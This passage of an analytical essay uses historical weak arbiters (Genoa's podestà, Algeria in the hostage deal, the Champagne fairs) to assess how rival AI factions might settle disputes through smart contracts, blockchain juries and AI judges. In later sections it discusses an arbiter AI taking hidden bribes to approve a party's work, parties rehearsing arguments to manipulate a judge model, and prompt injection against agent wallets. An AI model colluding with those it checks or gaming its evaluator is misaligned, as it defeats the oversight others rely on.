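Historians before Greif disagreed about why this worked. Some thought the podestà was only an administrator and that the gains from cooperation kept the clans peaceful. But the same gains had not prevented civil war before he came. Others thought he imposed peace by force, but that doesn't explain why he never made himself dictator.

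Greif answers this question with a game between two clans and a podestà. Suppose that peace is worth 100 to each clan in the long run, that sole control of Genoa is worth 200, and that fighting a war reduces a clan's payoff by 30. Without a podestà, a defeated clan loses everything. A clan with a 70% chance of winning then expects 0.7 × 200 − 30 = 110 from an attack, which is more than the 100 from peace, so it attacks.

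The podestà in Greif's game fights an attacker only if the other clan fights too. That clan has a reason to resist, because it will get no help if it gives up. The podestà has a reason to join in, because he won't be fighting alone. If they win, the attacker goes back to its normal share of the city's income. An attack therefore pays only if

chance of winning × (200 − 100) > 30,

and the podestà keeps the peace if he can hold that chance below 30%.

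A podestà might also sell his help to an attacking clan, but the same commitment problem that keeps rivals from trading makes it hard for them to bribe their arbiter. Once the clan controls the city, he can make it pay only by threatening to fight it, so it will never pay more than he could expect to gain from that fight. A podestà who would almost certainly lose can expect nothing, and he knows this when the clan makes its offer. If the clan paid him in advance instead, it would have to trust him to help.

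The table gives three podestàs of different strength, on the assumption that control of Genoa would be worth 150 to any of them.

| His chance of beating one clan alone | Attacker's chance against him and the other clan | Value of attacking (peace is worth 100) | Most he can expect for colluding | Lowest wage that keeps him loyal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 50% | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 15% | 25% | 95 | 0 | 40 |
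| 50% | 10% | 80 | 45 | 83 |

The weakest podestà fails because attacking is still profitable. With these numbers he is worse than no podestà, since an attacker that loses now keeps its income. The strongest one deters attacks easily, but Genoa has to pay him twice as much as the middle one to stop him from joining a clan. The middle podestà is the cheapest and keeps the peace, though only narrowly.

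### How Genoa kept him neutral

A clan could still have tied the podestà's interests to its own through a marriage or a share in a business. Genoa therefore forbade him and his close relatives to marry, trade, buy property or even socialize there. Until the city built him a house, he moved between districts so that he wouldn't grow close to the clan that dominated any one of them. A council with members from each part of the city chose him, under the supervision of the outgoing podestà.

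When the podestà's term ended, he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, and he paid any fines before leaving. He and his soldiers then could not return for several years. Many Italian cities hired podestàs, so a good record could win him another post. Genoa also had a reputation to protect, because good candidates would avoid a city that didn't pay.

No podestà ever tried to seize Genoa. The city's long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, compared with 3% over the previous three decades, and by 1314 it was more than 46 times its level in 1160. The podestà system can't explain all of this growth, since Italian trade was expanding generally. Pisa's experience suggests that the balance between clans mattered more than the office. Pisa also had podestàs from 1190, but its dominant clan, the Visconti, soon controlled the post. Pisa began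 appointing outsiders only after 1237, by which time the Visconti had fought a war with another powerful family.

### Why the arrangement broke down

The podestà stopped the clans from fighting but left them armed. He had an interest in keeping them equally strong, because his small force could decide a war only if the clans were evenly matched, and he lost his pay if one clan took over. The clans went on fortifying their houses, recruiting followers and teaching their children to take revenge. Feuds became so violent that clans asked the pope for permission to build private churches, because killers attacked people even in public churches.

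Meanwhile the city grew richer. In the example above, suppose the extra value of controlling Genoa doubles from 100 to 200 while a war still costs 30. An attack is now worthwhile if it has more than a 15% chance of success, so a podestà who can only hold the attacker's chance to 25% can no longer deter an attack. Greif finds the same problem in Genoa's history, where the gains from rebellion kept rising but the punishment did not. Trade also made new families rich enough to form armed factions, so there were more groups to keep in balance.

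From 1311 Genoa tried stronger rulers, including the king of Germany. The system collapsed in 1339, and the city had 39 revolts and civil wars over the next two hundred years.

Some property was safe during those wars because its owners were powerful, not because a weak outsider protected it. After Venice defeated Genoa in 1381, Genoa could not repay its debts, so it gave its creditors tax revenues instead. The creditors formed the Bank of San Giorgio, which eventually governed most of Genoa's territory. In a history published in 1532, Machiavelli wrote that whoever took power in Genoa had to respect the bank's rights, because it had arms, money and influence of its own.

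### Hostages for money

The United States was far stronger than Iran in 1980, but it could not free the Americans Iran was holding hostage, and a military rescue had failed. Iran could not reach the billions of dollars that the United States had frozen in November 1979. Neither side would release what it held before the other did.

Iran and the United States asked Algeria to act as intermediary. The resulting agreement, the Algiers Accords, was unusual because the two countries did not sign a joint treaty. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) set out the "interdependent commitments" that each had made to Algeria. Carter (1981) accepted these terms for the United States in *Statement of Adherence on the United States-Iran Agreement*. The accompanying undertakings became binding only when both governments had delivered matching statements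 to Algeria, so rivals who would not deal directly still had one authoritative text.

The exchange then went as follows:

1. On 20 January 1981, the United States had Iranian assets moved into an escrow account at the Bank of England. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1986), the account was in the name of Algeria's central bank. The agreed sum was at least $7.955 billion.
2. Algeria had to certify that the 52 hostages had left Iran safely.
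3. Algeria's central bank would then instruct the Bank of England to release the assets.
4. Until Algeria had certified the departure, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice, as the Government of Algeria specified. If the deal lapsed, the assets would go back to the United States.

Because of the last step, Iran could not collect the money and keep the hostages, and the United States could not get the hostages back and then cancel. If the United States gave notice of cancellation and Algeria certified the hostages' departure within the 72 hours, the money still went to Iran.

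The hostages were free that day, as Ronald Reagan took office, according to *The Day Algiers Secured the Release of American Hostages Held in Iran*, from the Embassy of Algeria in Washington. About $3.7 billion of the money in escrow repaid Iran's loans from groups of banks, $1.4 billion stayed there to cover disputed debts, and Iran received the remaining $2.9 billion.

Algeria could not punish the United States or Iran, but it didn't need to. The money was already out of American hands, and Algeria only had to confirm that the hostages had left Iran, which was easy because they flew out on Algerian planes. Stealing the money would have required both Algeria and the Bank of England, because the Bank held it but could release it only on Algeria's instruction. Similarly, a two-of-three escrow stops an arbiter from acting alone.

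### The claims that remained

Thousands of American citizens and companies also had claims against Iran, mostly over broken contracts and seized property. Iran and the United States agreed to end the lawsuits and send the claims to binding arbitration before a tribunal in The Hague. Each government appoints three of the tribunal's nine judges, and those six choose the other three.

Iran had to put up security for the tribunal's awards. Part of its returned assets went into a security account until the balance reached $1 billion, and Iran had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The account was at a Dutch bank, again in the name of Algeria's central bank. Under a treaty printed in the Tractatenblad (1981), the official Dutch treaty series, the account's sole purpose was to secure and pay the tribunal's awards. The treaty also gave the banks immunity from jurisdiction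 while they did this, which protected them from claimants who might have sought the money through another court.

The tribunal has awarded Americans more than $2.5 billion, over twice the original deposit, so the account could cover the awards only because Iran kept adding to it. The tribunal also ruled for Iran in 1986, in a case about money left in escrow after the banks had recovered their loans. In 1987 the United States returned about $450 million to Iran.

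Iran's compliance later weakened. In December 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had been in breach since late 1992 by letting the account stay below the minimum. The tribunal said it expected Iran to comply, but could not force it to deposit money. By then the tribunal had decided most of the large private claims, so Iran presumably had less to gain from maintaining the system. Claims between the two governments were still before the tribunal nearly forty years after the hostages went home.

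The money already in the account could pay an award whether or not Iran agreed with the ruling. But Iran's promise to add more depended on whether it still found the arrangement worthwhile. A bond that has to last for decades has this weakness unless the parties deposit the full amount at the start, which ties up more of their wealth.

### Judges who had only records

Merchants at medieval fairs often traded with strangers who would be hundreds of miles away by the time anyone discovered a fraud. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how a judge with no police could have kept merchants honest. Their example was the Champagne fairs in northeastern France, the center of European trade in the thirteenth century.

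In their model, no two merchants ever meet twice, and nobody knows how a new partner has behaved in the past. Without a judge, everyone cheats. With one, each deal goes through the following steps:

1. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, and each is either honest or cheats.
3. A victim can pay to bring a complaint, but only if it consulted the judge beforehand.
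4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages. The cheat is free to refuse.
5. The judge records any refusal, and from then on no merchant who consults the judge will deal honestly with the cheat.

Suppose an honest trade brings each side 1, cheating an honest partner brings α, and consulting the judge costs Q. Let δ be the weight that a merchant gives to its next trade compared with the present one, and let F be what it costs a cheat to pay the damages. The system works if

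(1 − Q) × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ F ≥ α − 1,

and if the damages the victim receives at least cover the cost of complaining.

A merchant who cheats will pay damages as long as they cost less than what the merchant can expect from all its future trade. The damages must also cancel out the extra profit from cheating, or merchants will cheat and pay. If the damages are too high, the cheat leaves for good, and victims stop complaining because they expect to get nothing.

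Milgrom and colleagues show that the conditions can hold even when cheating is very tempting. In one of their examples, cheating brings seven times the profit of an honest trade, consulting the judge costs a third of the honest profit, and half of any damages paid never reaches the victim. With δ at 0.9, future trade is worth six times the profit of one honest trade. The extra profit from cheating is the same amount, so damages that cost the cheat that much are just enough to deter cheating. With δ at 0.8, future trade is worth only 2.7 times the honest profit, which is less than the damages needed, and the system fails.

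The earlier exchange between systems A and B, in which honesty brought 4 and cheating 10, also fits this model. The damages must cost the cheat at least 6, and if consulting the judge costs 0.4, the conditions can hold when δ is at least 0.625. That is only slightly above the 0.6 regular partners needed, so a good record keeper who charges a small fee can make strangers almost as trustworthy as regular partners.

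Merchants consult the judge for selfish reasons, because they can't bring a complaint otherwise and because partners cheat those who don't. Consulting the judge also helps to keep cheats out, which benefits everyone else. The judge earns a fee on every deal, even when there are no disputes.

### When the record keeper is corrupt

A judge whose records can ruin a merchant could use that power to extort money. In a second version of the model, the judge threatens to report a false unpaid judgment unless an honest merchant pays a bribe. The merchant refuses because it expects that paying once would lead to demands at every later trade. The judge then loses the merchant's fee for that deal and gains nothing from the threat.

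This defense works only if future trade is valuable enough. A merchant who gives in will expect to be squeezed forever, so its best plan is to pay once, cheat its next partner and leave. For refusal to be better than that, even when the bribe is tiny, α must not exceed

1 + (1 − Q) × (2δ − 1) / (1 − δ).

In the exchange between A and B, this raises the minimum δ from 0.625 to about 0.73. In the example with the sevenfold temptation, the limit on α is 6.3, so the system that barely worked with an honest judge fails with one who can extort.

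Milgrom and colleagues think a different kind of corruption is harder to prevent. A merchant with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to hide it, cheat an unsuspecting partner and share the profit with the judge. The victim couldn't tell that the record was false until it was too late. They did not solve this problem. An arbiter between AI factions would have the same opportunity whenever its records were the only ones the other side could see.

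### What historians found at the fairs

Unlike the judges in the model, those at the Champagne fairs could use force. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reexamined the historical evidence and found that public authorities enforced the contracts. By 1174 the counts of Champagne had appointed officials called fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could fine merchants, confiscate their goods and imprison them. Merchants could appeal against a warden's ruling to higher courts, as the city of Milan did in 1296 after the wardens banned it from the fairs.

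Merchants could also take disputes to town and church courts. Town courts earned fees from their cases, and Edwards and Ogilvie argue that competition among the courts encouraged them all to be impartial.

Milgrom and colleagues described their model as a simplification that did not portray any one place or date, and they mentioned that the fairs locked up merchants caught cheating. In a 2025 review for Truth on the Market, *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, Nicholas Almendares notes that some research casts doubt on whether the law merchant, the private code behind the model, ever existed as a legal code.

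The criticism doesn't affect the mathematics, but it removes the best-known example of a powerless judge whom merchants obeyed. It does less to weaken the idea of punishing cheats by exclusion. The count relied on force within Champagne, but outside it he relied on people's wish to keep trading there. His soldiers could not reach Italy, so when men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants on their way to the fairs in 1242–3, he threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims received compensation. In 1221 he agreed to ban Flemish merchants if the countess of Flanders failed to repay a loan.

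The counts also had good reasons to be impartial. The fairs earned them a lot of money, and the fair towns had no powerful local merchants who might demand special treatment. This changed after 1285, when Champagne came under the French king. Philip IV had wars to pay for and was soon fighting Flanders. In 1291 he had Italian merchants arrested and freed them only for large payments. On 2 January 1297, royal officials at the fair in Lagny arrested every Flemish merchant there and sold their goods for the king.

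Tax revenue from the five best-documented fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9, and to 1,760 by about 1310. Philip was a stronger enforcer than the counts had been, but he had a quarrel with one group of merchants and could take more from the others than he would earn from the fairs, so the merchants went elsewhere.

### When a loser accepts the ruling

The table compares the cases. It lists the Champagne model separately from the fairs themselves because the model's judges never existed in that form.

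| | Balance between the rivals | What the arbiter held | Temptation to cheat | What ended the role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Podestà of Genoa | Two clans of similar strength | A small army and the city's courts | Joining one clan, or seizing power | The prize grew and more factions armed |
| Algeria and the claims tribunal | Hostages on one side, frozen money on the other | Control over the release of deposits | Certifying falsely, or diverting the money | Certification ended with the release, and Iran later stopped topping up the account |
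| Judges in the Champagne model | Many traders, none of them essential | Records of unpaid judgments | Extortion and hiding bad records | Outside the model, states took over enforcement |
| Counts and kings at the real fairs | Merchants from many cities | Courts, prisons and access to the fairs | Seizing merchants' goods | A king who gained more from plunder than from fees |

A party that loses a case will accept the ruling if defiance would cost it more. The cost of defiance has up to three parts: the deposit that the arbiter can withhold (D), the future business that the party would lose (B), and the harm that others would do to it in response (H). If the ruling costs the loser L, it obeys when

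L < D + B + H.

The main reason to comply was the deposits in the Algiers Accords, future business in the Champagne model, and the prospect of fighting the podestà and the other clan together in Genoa. The arbiter's own strength enters the formula only by adding to H, so a weak arbiter can be effective if the other terms are large.

The formula also implies a limit on what a weak arbiter can decide. If a faction has 20 on deposit, expects 25 from future trade and fears 5 of harm from others, it stands to lose 50 by disobeying. It will therefore obey a ruling that makes it lose 40, but not one that makes it lose 60. Milgrom and colleagues note that judges at the fairs had to keep their awards below the value of attending future fairs. Similarly, a human court might settle disputes over a shipment of chips, but a ruling that told a faction to give up its largest datacentre would fail. A careful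 arbiter would refuse such cases, because everyone who saw the faction disobey would have less confidence in the next ruling.

None of this protects the arbiter from a party that expects to win everything. Genoa's rival clans tolerated a podestà, an outsider hired to govern the city, only while neither side was confident of taking control.

The weak arbiters also had something to lose. A podestà wanted his wage and his next job, and the counts of Champagne wanted their revenue. Algeria had less at stake, but its task was short and public, and it had few chances to cheat.

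### Where the comparison with AI fails

The podestàs, the Algerian diplomats and the judges at the fairs were about as intelligent as the parties they dealt with and could understand their disputes. A podestà who saw a clan fortifying its towers knew what it meant. Judges at the fairs could examine a roll of cloth, and the Algerians could count 52 people boarding a plane. Human judges of AI factions would often lack that understanding, and incentives that keep a judge honest don't help if the judge can't tell who cheated. In the 2026 scenario, for example, the experts found the evidence about Agent-4 ambiguous.

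Genoa's method also needed a podestà with some military force. He had few soldiers, but they were human like the clans' fighters, and they could decide a battle between equally strong clans. In a conflict between advanced AI systems, people might add no strength to either side. In Greif's game, an arbiter who adds no strength deters nobody, so any deterrence would have to come from deposits, future trade or other factions. People could still have some influence if they controlled something both sides needed, such as electricity or chip factories, but both sides would then have a reason to take it from them.

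Bribery could also be easier. The podestà was hard to bribe partly because no clan could credibly promise to pay him after it had won. An AI that could prove which program it was running might be able to make that promise to a human judge, though the judge could not offer equally good proof in return. The same technology would let rivals trust each other, but at an earlier stage it could help one of them corrupt the judge they both relied on.

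Finally, the arbiters in these cases had other customers or a life to return to. A podestà who served Genoa well could hope for a post in another city, and his home city would hear of any misconduct. If two or three AI factions held nearly all the wealth, a human arbiter who lost their confidence would have nobody else to work for, and one who had secretly helped the winner might never need another job.

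## What automated contracts cannot settle, and whether a machine could judge it

Rivals who doubt that a human arbiter could understand their dispute or would stay honest have good reason to leave as much as possible to software. A smart contract can hold a deposit and pay it out when the conditions in its code are met. Both sides can read the code beforehand, it runs quickly, and neither side can get an exception by arguing for one.

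*The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that a smart contract can be the agreement, the escrow agent and the court at once. In its example, an AI agent deposits payment for a computation. A second agent does the work and submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished. The contract then checks the proof and releases the money.

This works well when a computer can check the result. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) describes a test of an escrow that paid for calculating the digital fingerprints of documents. In one version, whoever controlled a particular account approved or rejected the result, and could get it wrong or never reply. In two others, the software recalculated the fingerprint before approving payment. If an arbiter could check B's work for A this way, with almost no errors, a bond just above 6 would keep B honest.

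Most of what rivals would want to trade is harder to check than a fingerprint.

### What "comparable" means in a shortage

Suppose system A promises system B the use of 1,000 chips of a certain model for 30 days, "or comparable capacity". B puts the price, 900 units, into a smart contract. A chip shortage begins, and A delivers 1,500 older chips instead. Each is two-thirds as fast, so their combined speed is the same. But the older chips exchange data more slowly, so B's job takes 45 days.

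The smart contract has no direct access to A's datacentre, so somebody has to report how many chips ran and for how long. A could exaggerate, and B could blame the chips for a delay that its own code caused. This is the oracle problem, the difficulty of getting reliable information about the outside world into an automated contract. Tamper-proof sensors or trusted execution environments might solve much of the problem here.

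A and B may agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether A kept its promise, as with the "working" chip design in the earlier example. A will point to the combined speed and B to the 15 lost days. Their contract is incomplete, meaning that it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation, and more data won't supply the missing terms. A judge might ask what A knew about B's job, what counts as comparable at other datacentres, and whether A kept newer chips for itself during the shortage.

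The two systems could have defined "comparable" in advance. If it meant equal combined speed, A would collect all 900 units and B would bear the whole delay. If it meant finishing B's job within 33 days, A would get nothing, even if B had written the job badly. A judge could instead award A 600 units because the job ran at two-thirds of the expected pace.

Capable AIs could write far more detailed contracts than people do, with fewer gaps. But 20 circumstances that may or may not arise can combine in more than a million ways. The rivals would have to agree on an outcome for each combination, or on a general rule that might give a bad result in some. Each extra clause would also give the cleverer side another place to hide a loophole.

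Some developers of tools for AI agents hold a similar view. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a draft standard for disputes between agents, starts from the premise that a valid cryptographic proof doesn't establish that a party has fulfilled its contract.

### When people overruled the code

Code can also be incomplete in a less obvious way, by allowing something that nobody relying on it had in mind. The best-known example is the DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016, investors put in about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. The fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it in words.

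The code let investors withdraw their share, but it sent the money before it reduced their recorded balance. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited this with a program that requested another payment while the previous one was still in progress. A program with a balance of 10 could collect 10 five times before the contract recorded the first withdrawal. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, almost a third of the fund.

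The withdrawal was arguably legitimate under the terms the investors had accepted, and somebody claiming to be the attacker published a letter saying so. The smart contract could not decide the question, because it had run exactly as written. Another of its rules kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, which gave people time to respond.

Ethereum's developers and users spent those weeks arguing about what to do. On 20 July, most of the people running the network switched to software that moved the ether to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it. A minority objected that nobody should reverse transactions on a blockchain. They kept the old record going, and it survives as Ethereum Classic.

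The people who settled the dispute were not neutral, since many of them owned ether or had invested in the DAO. Their decision took effect because enough of them installed the new software. An AI faction that ran most of a blockchain's computers could impose its own reading of a contract in the same way. The dispute shows why code may need an interpreter, but the way it was settled is a poor model for choosing one.

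### Paying strangers to vote

Later systems made such decisions routine by paying people to vote on them. Kleros, a blockchain court, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its tokens. Jurors who vote with the majority earn a fee, and those in the minority can lose part of their deposit. Nobody checks the verdict against the truth, so each juror has to guess how the others will vote, and the obvious guess is often, but not always, the true answer.

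Holders of a token called UMA vote on disputed bets for the prediction market Polymarket. In 2025 they had to decide whether Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, had worn a suit before July. Traders had staked more than $200 million on the question. Public photographs showed what he had worn, so the dispute was about what the word "suit" meant. Many news outlets called his outfit a suit, but the voters decided that it wasn't one.

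Voting power can also be bought. In March 2025, UMA voters ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two countries had not yet signed one. About $7 million depended on the ruling, and the press reported that one large token holder had cast about a quarter of the votes.

A rich party might not have to buy votes. In 2015, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, described a cheaper attack. Suppose each juror earns 1 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. System A publicly promises 1.1 to any juror who votes for A and ends up in the minority. The table shows what a juror then receives.

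| | Most other jurors vote for A | Most other jurors vote for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The juror votes for A | 1 | 1.1, paid by A |
| The juror votes for B | 0 | 1 |

A juror earns more by voting for A, whatever the other jurors do. If every juror sees this, they all vote for A, and A wins the case without having to pay what it promised. The attack depends on jurors believing A's promise, and an AI faction would be unusually easy to believe if it could prove which program controlled its money.

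### Escrow and courts for AI agents

Developers began to offer similar services to AI agents in 2025 and 2026. One example is ERC-8183, a standard for escrow contracts. A client deposits the payment, a provider does the job, and an evaluator decides whether to pay the provider or refund the client (*Tempting the Agent*, 2026).

The evaluator can itself be an AI agent. *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (2026) warns that the two parties then need less trust in each other, but both must trust the evaluator. A provider could bribe the evaluator, secretly run it, fill the pool of candidates with its own agents, or slip in a dishonest evaluator just as the blockchain records the appointment.

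The *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) treats the seller's order system as the authority on whether the seller delivered and how much the buyer can get back, and it makes an arbiter optional. This arrangement may be good enough for booking a hotel, but an AI system wouldn't accept its rival's records as the authority in a dispute between them.

On 7 February 2026, an AI agent posted an "Agent Escrow Protocol" on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and called it the first complete legal system for autonomous agents. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of the post, which addresses the case where Agent A pays Agent B for a service that B never delivers. Under the proposal, a contract holds the payment. Neutral arbitrators who have staked their own money settle disputes and can split the payment between the parties. Another program limits each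 agent's spending, so that a malicious instruction hidden in a message can't empty the agent's wallet.

The post is weak evidence that AIs would want courts. Dube and colleagues inspected the software that most Moltbook agents run on and concluded that an agent's identity files and instructions largely determine what it writes. For one representative agent, this fixed material made up more than 99% of the text the model read before replying to a typical post. The escrow proposal may therefore reflect instructions from the agent's owner, or what people had already written about smart contracts.

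The most ambitious project is Internet Court. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reported on 10 July that 27 companies had launched it as an open standard combining payment, escrow and dispute resolution. Many separate AI systems, called validators, would vote on each case. Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents* says that up to 1,500 validators could vote, with a verdict in minutes. Vaughn's *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* (2026) gives 1,001 validators and a price below $1.50 per case. Vaughn appears to be an AI system that writes for the news site Forkast, so the price needs better confirmation.

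The table separates what these projects offer from how far they had got.

| System | Who decides a dispute | Stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERC-8183 escrow | An evaluator, who may be an AI agent | Published standard, which researchers tested with worthless tokens |
| Agentic Settlement Protocol | The seller's order system, with an optional arbiter | A reference version run by the company XDC AI |
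| Agent Escrow Protocol | Arbitrators who stake their own money | A proposal on Moltbook |
| Internet Court | A large panel of AI validators | Launched as a standard, but Unchained describes the GenLayer network behind it as not yet live, and COIN360 found no legal jurisdiction for its rulings |

Large adoption figures can also mislead. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied ERC-8004, a standard that gives agents a public identity and a record of reviews. By 13 May 2026, owners had registered about 173,000 agents on three blockchains, but only about 12,000 had a valid registration file that listed at least one way to reach a service.

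Depending on the blockchain, between 59% and 91% of ERC-8004 reviewers appeared to belong to coordinated groups of fake accounts, and the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation was less than six cents. The standard also includes a registry for independent checks of an agent's work, the closest thing it has to a judge, but Xiong and colleagues found no sign that anyone had deployed it, so agents had hardly anywhere to have a dispute decided.

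### How well AI models judge

If a contract needs interpretation, an AI might provide it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided. Versions of the case varied in whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent.

Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The human judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken the test responded much like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model to act more like the judges.

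Posner described a second experiment in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. Participants had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a case. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found that GPT, Gemini and Claude also chose much more uniform sentences in two fictional criminal cases than 123 retired judges did.

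Posner doubts that following rules rigidly makes the models better judges, and asked his audience whether they would want law students, who do the same, on the bench. Rival AI factions might well prefer such judges, because they are easier to predict and the factions have little use for a judge's sympathy.

But a model that answers one version of a case consistently may change its answer when the wording changes. The law professor Jonathan Choi used a computer to reword five questions about the meaning of contracts and other texts, each in 2,000 ways. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) reports that in his study, the answers of various models depended considerably on the wording.

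Purushothama and colleagues ran a broader test of 15 models on 138 insurance disputes. They asked about each dispute in nine ways, some of which differed only in details such as "yes or no" versus "no or yes". These small changes could produce very different conclusions. The models' answers matched those of 1,338 people moderately at best. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping. The model answered some prompts with an unqualified yes and others with an unqualified no.

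These results may partly be out of date, because GPT-4o and the models in the insurance study are well behind those of late 2026. So are the three models tested in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which scored below 40% for legal reasoning on an exam for members of a Polish appeal board. But as recently as January 2026, the legal scholars Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argued in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models were not yet fit for judges' chambers.

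More recent evidence suggests that better models won't remove the problem entirely. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 designs for AI judges that classified responses rather than deciding lawsuits. On average, the judges were right 96.5% of the time. But on ambiguous items, two judges that differed only in the underlying model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Replacing a short prompt with a long, detailed one also cut the rate of lenient verdicts from 81.3% to 52.4%.

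"Comparable capacity" is ambiguous in this way. If these figures carried over to contracts, the choice of model would decide more than a third of such disputes. A and B could each test the candidate models on the disputes they expected to have, and would then argue about which model should be the judge instead of about the contract.

### AI arbitrators on the market

Companies already sell AI arbitration. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, by Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), presents Arbitrus, which two of the three authors built and sell through their company. They say it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of resolving a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000.

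Arbitrus's sellers base their claim of equal performance on 100 hypothetical cases. They graded its opinions themselves and found no invented material, no incomplete answers and only two poorly grounded sources. Those counts don't show whether the right side won. Before anyone could take the claim seriously, independent arbitrators would have to decide the same cases without seeing the machine's answers.

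The American Arbitration Association, a large, established private provider of arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue only in writing. The association, which too has an interest in the product's success, had trained it on more than 1,500 earlier awards. Vaughn reports that the system was in use by July 2026. It is evidence that an AI can help with routine disputes, but a human arbitrator still reviews each draft and issues the award, and the parties are people and companies who can turn to a court if the process goes badly wrong.

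### The case for a third AI as arbiter

A panel of human judges might need three months to decide what "comparable" meant, and the shortage could be over by then. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) advises organizations to name arbitrators and cancellation periods for important deals between agents, but warns that these remedies work "only at human speed". An AI arbiter could rule while B's job was still running, so A would have time to add chips.

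An AI arbiter could also understand more of the evidence than a human judge. To find out why the job took 45 days, the arbiter might have to read all of B's code and work out how it would have run on the promised chips. A human judge would have to rely on experts, who might themselves rely on an AI.

A machine judge's greatest advantage may be secrecy. The dispute could turn on whether A was hoarding newer chips, but A won't want B to see its full inventory, and B won't want A to see its code. A human judge who read both would remember them. The rivals could instead run an AI inside a trusted execution environment, let it read everything, and erase it after it issues a short ruling.

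Even a short ruling reveals some private information. Suppose B brings 20 complaints, and each depends on whether A has more than a certain number of spare chips. If B chooses the numbers well, 20 yes-or-no rulings are enough to identify exactly how many spare chips A has from about a million possibilities. Requiring B to stake money on each complaint would make this expensive but not impossible. Erasing the arbiter also makes an appeal harder, because nobody can ask it later how it reached its decision.

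A machine judge could also tell the parties in advance how it would rule. Gandall and colleagues discuss a hypothetical legal system in which people can ask before they act and get the answer they would get in court. Before delivering the 1,500 older chips, A could then have asked whether they would be acceptable, and B would have had 30 days to look for something better.

### The case against it

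The rivals would have to agree on who trained the arbiter, since neither would accept a model from the other. If an outside company trained it, both would have to trust that company's staff and security. Each would also have to believe that the other had never tampered with the training data, which a digital fingerprint of the finished model couldn't show.

Using many models doesn't necessarily help, because they may share flaws. Suppose each model decides 10% of cases wrongly. If five models made their mistakes independently, a majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would be wrong in 10% of cases, and a panel of 1,001 would do no better. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so a real panel's error rate is probably somewhere between these two.

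A party that can find out in advance how a model will rule can also rehearse its argument. Suppose A deserves to lose, but one in ten ways of wording its argument would win the case. If A has its own copy of the judge, it can test 50 versions in private. Assuming that each has an independent chance of working, A is 99.5% likely to find one that does. If B can do the same, an honest party would risk losing its bond about as often as a cheat, so the bond would no longer deter cheating.

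The more thoroughly rival AI systems can examine a machine judge, the better they can learn to manipulate it. Keeping the model secret until the hearing would prevent them from rehearsing arguments against it, but then neither side could inspect it for bias or hidden instructions. The rivals could reduce the problem by drawing a judge at random from a large set of approved models, or by having software reword every argument before the judge reads it. Both remedies work best if no single wording fools most of the models.

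The arbiter might also make a secret deal with one side. In Yudkowsky's example of the staple maker and the paperclip maker, an AI that is supposed to check another's work accepts a share of the universe in exchange for approving it. A party could similarly hide an offer in its evidence, where the arbiter would recognize it and the rival would miss it. Even an arbiter that expects to be erased may care about what happens afterwards, so it could still be bribed. If it wanted its developer's models to spread, for example, a promise to use more of them might be enough.

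### Where a human judge still has an advantage

Machines already seem at least as good as people at checking measurements and applying clear rules consistently, and they can read far more evidence. Any advantage people keep is in disputes over open-ended terms like "comparable", where competent judges could disagree.

Posner wants a human to "flip the coin" in close cases of this kind, according to the University of Chicago Law School, because people could then argue about the result. He also pointed out that the reasons an AI gives may not be what led to its decision. These are good arguments for human judges in courts that govern people, who need to be able to challenge those in power. Rival AIs might not care who flips the coin, and could use a cryptographic lottery to settle a true toss-up.

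Human judges have two advantages that would matter to rival AIs. Neither side trained them, and neither has a copy to practice on. A party can study a judge's past decisions, but it can't privately test 50 versions of an argument on the judge and pick the one that works. The second advantage would shrink if AIs learned to predict individual people accurately. Drawing the judge by lot after both sides had submitted their arguments would help preserve it.

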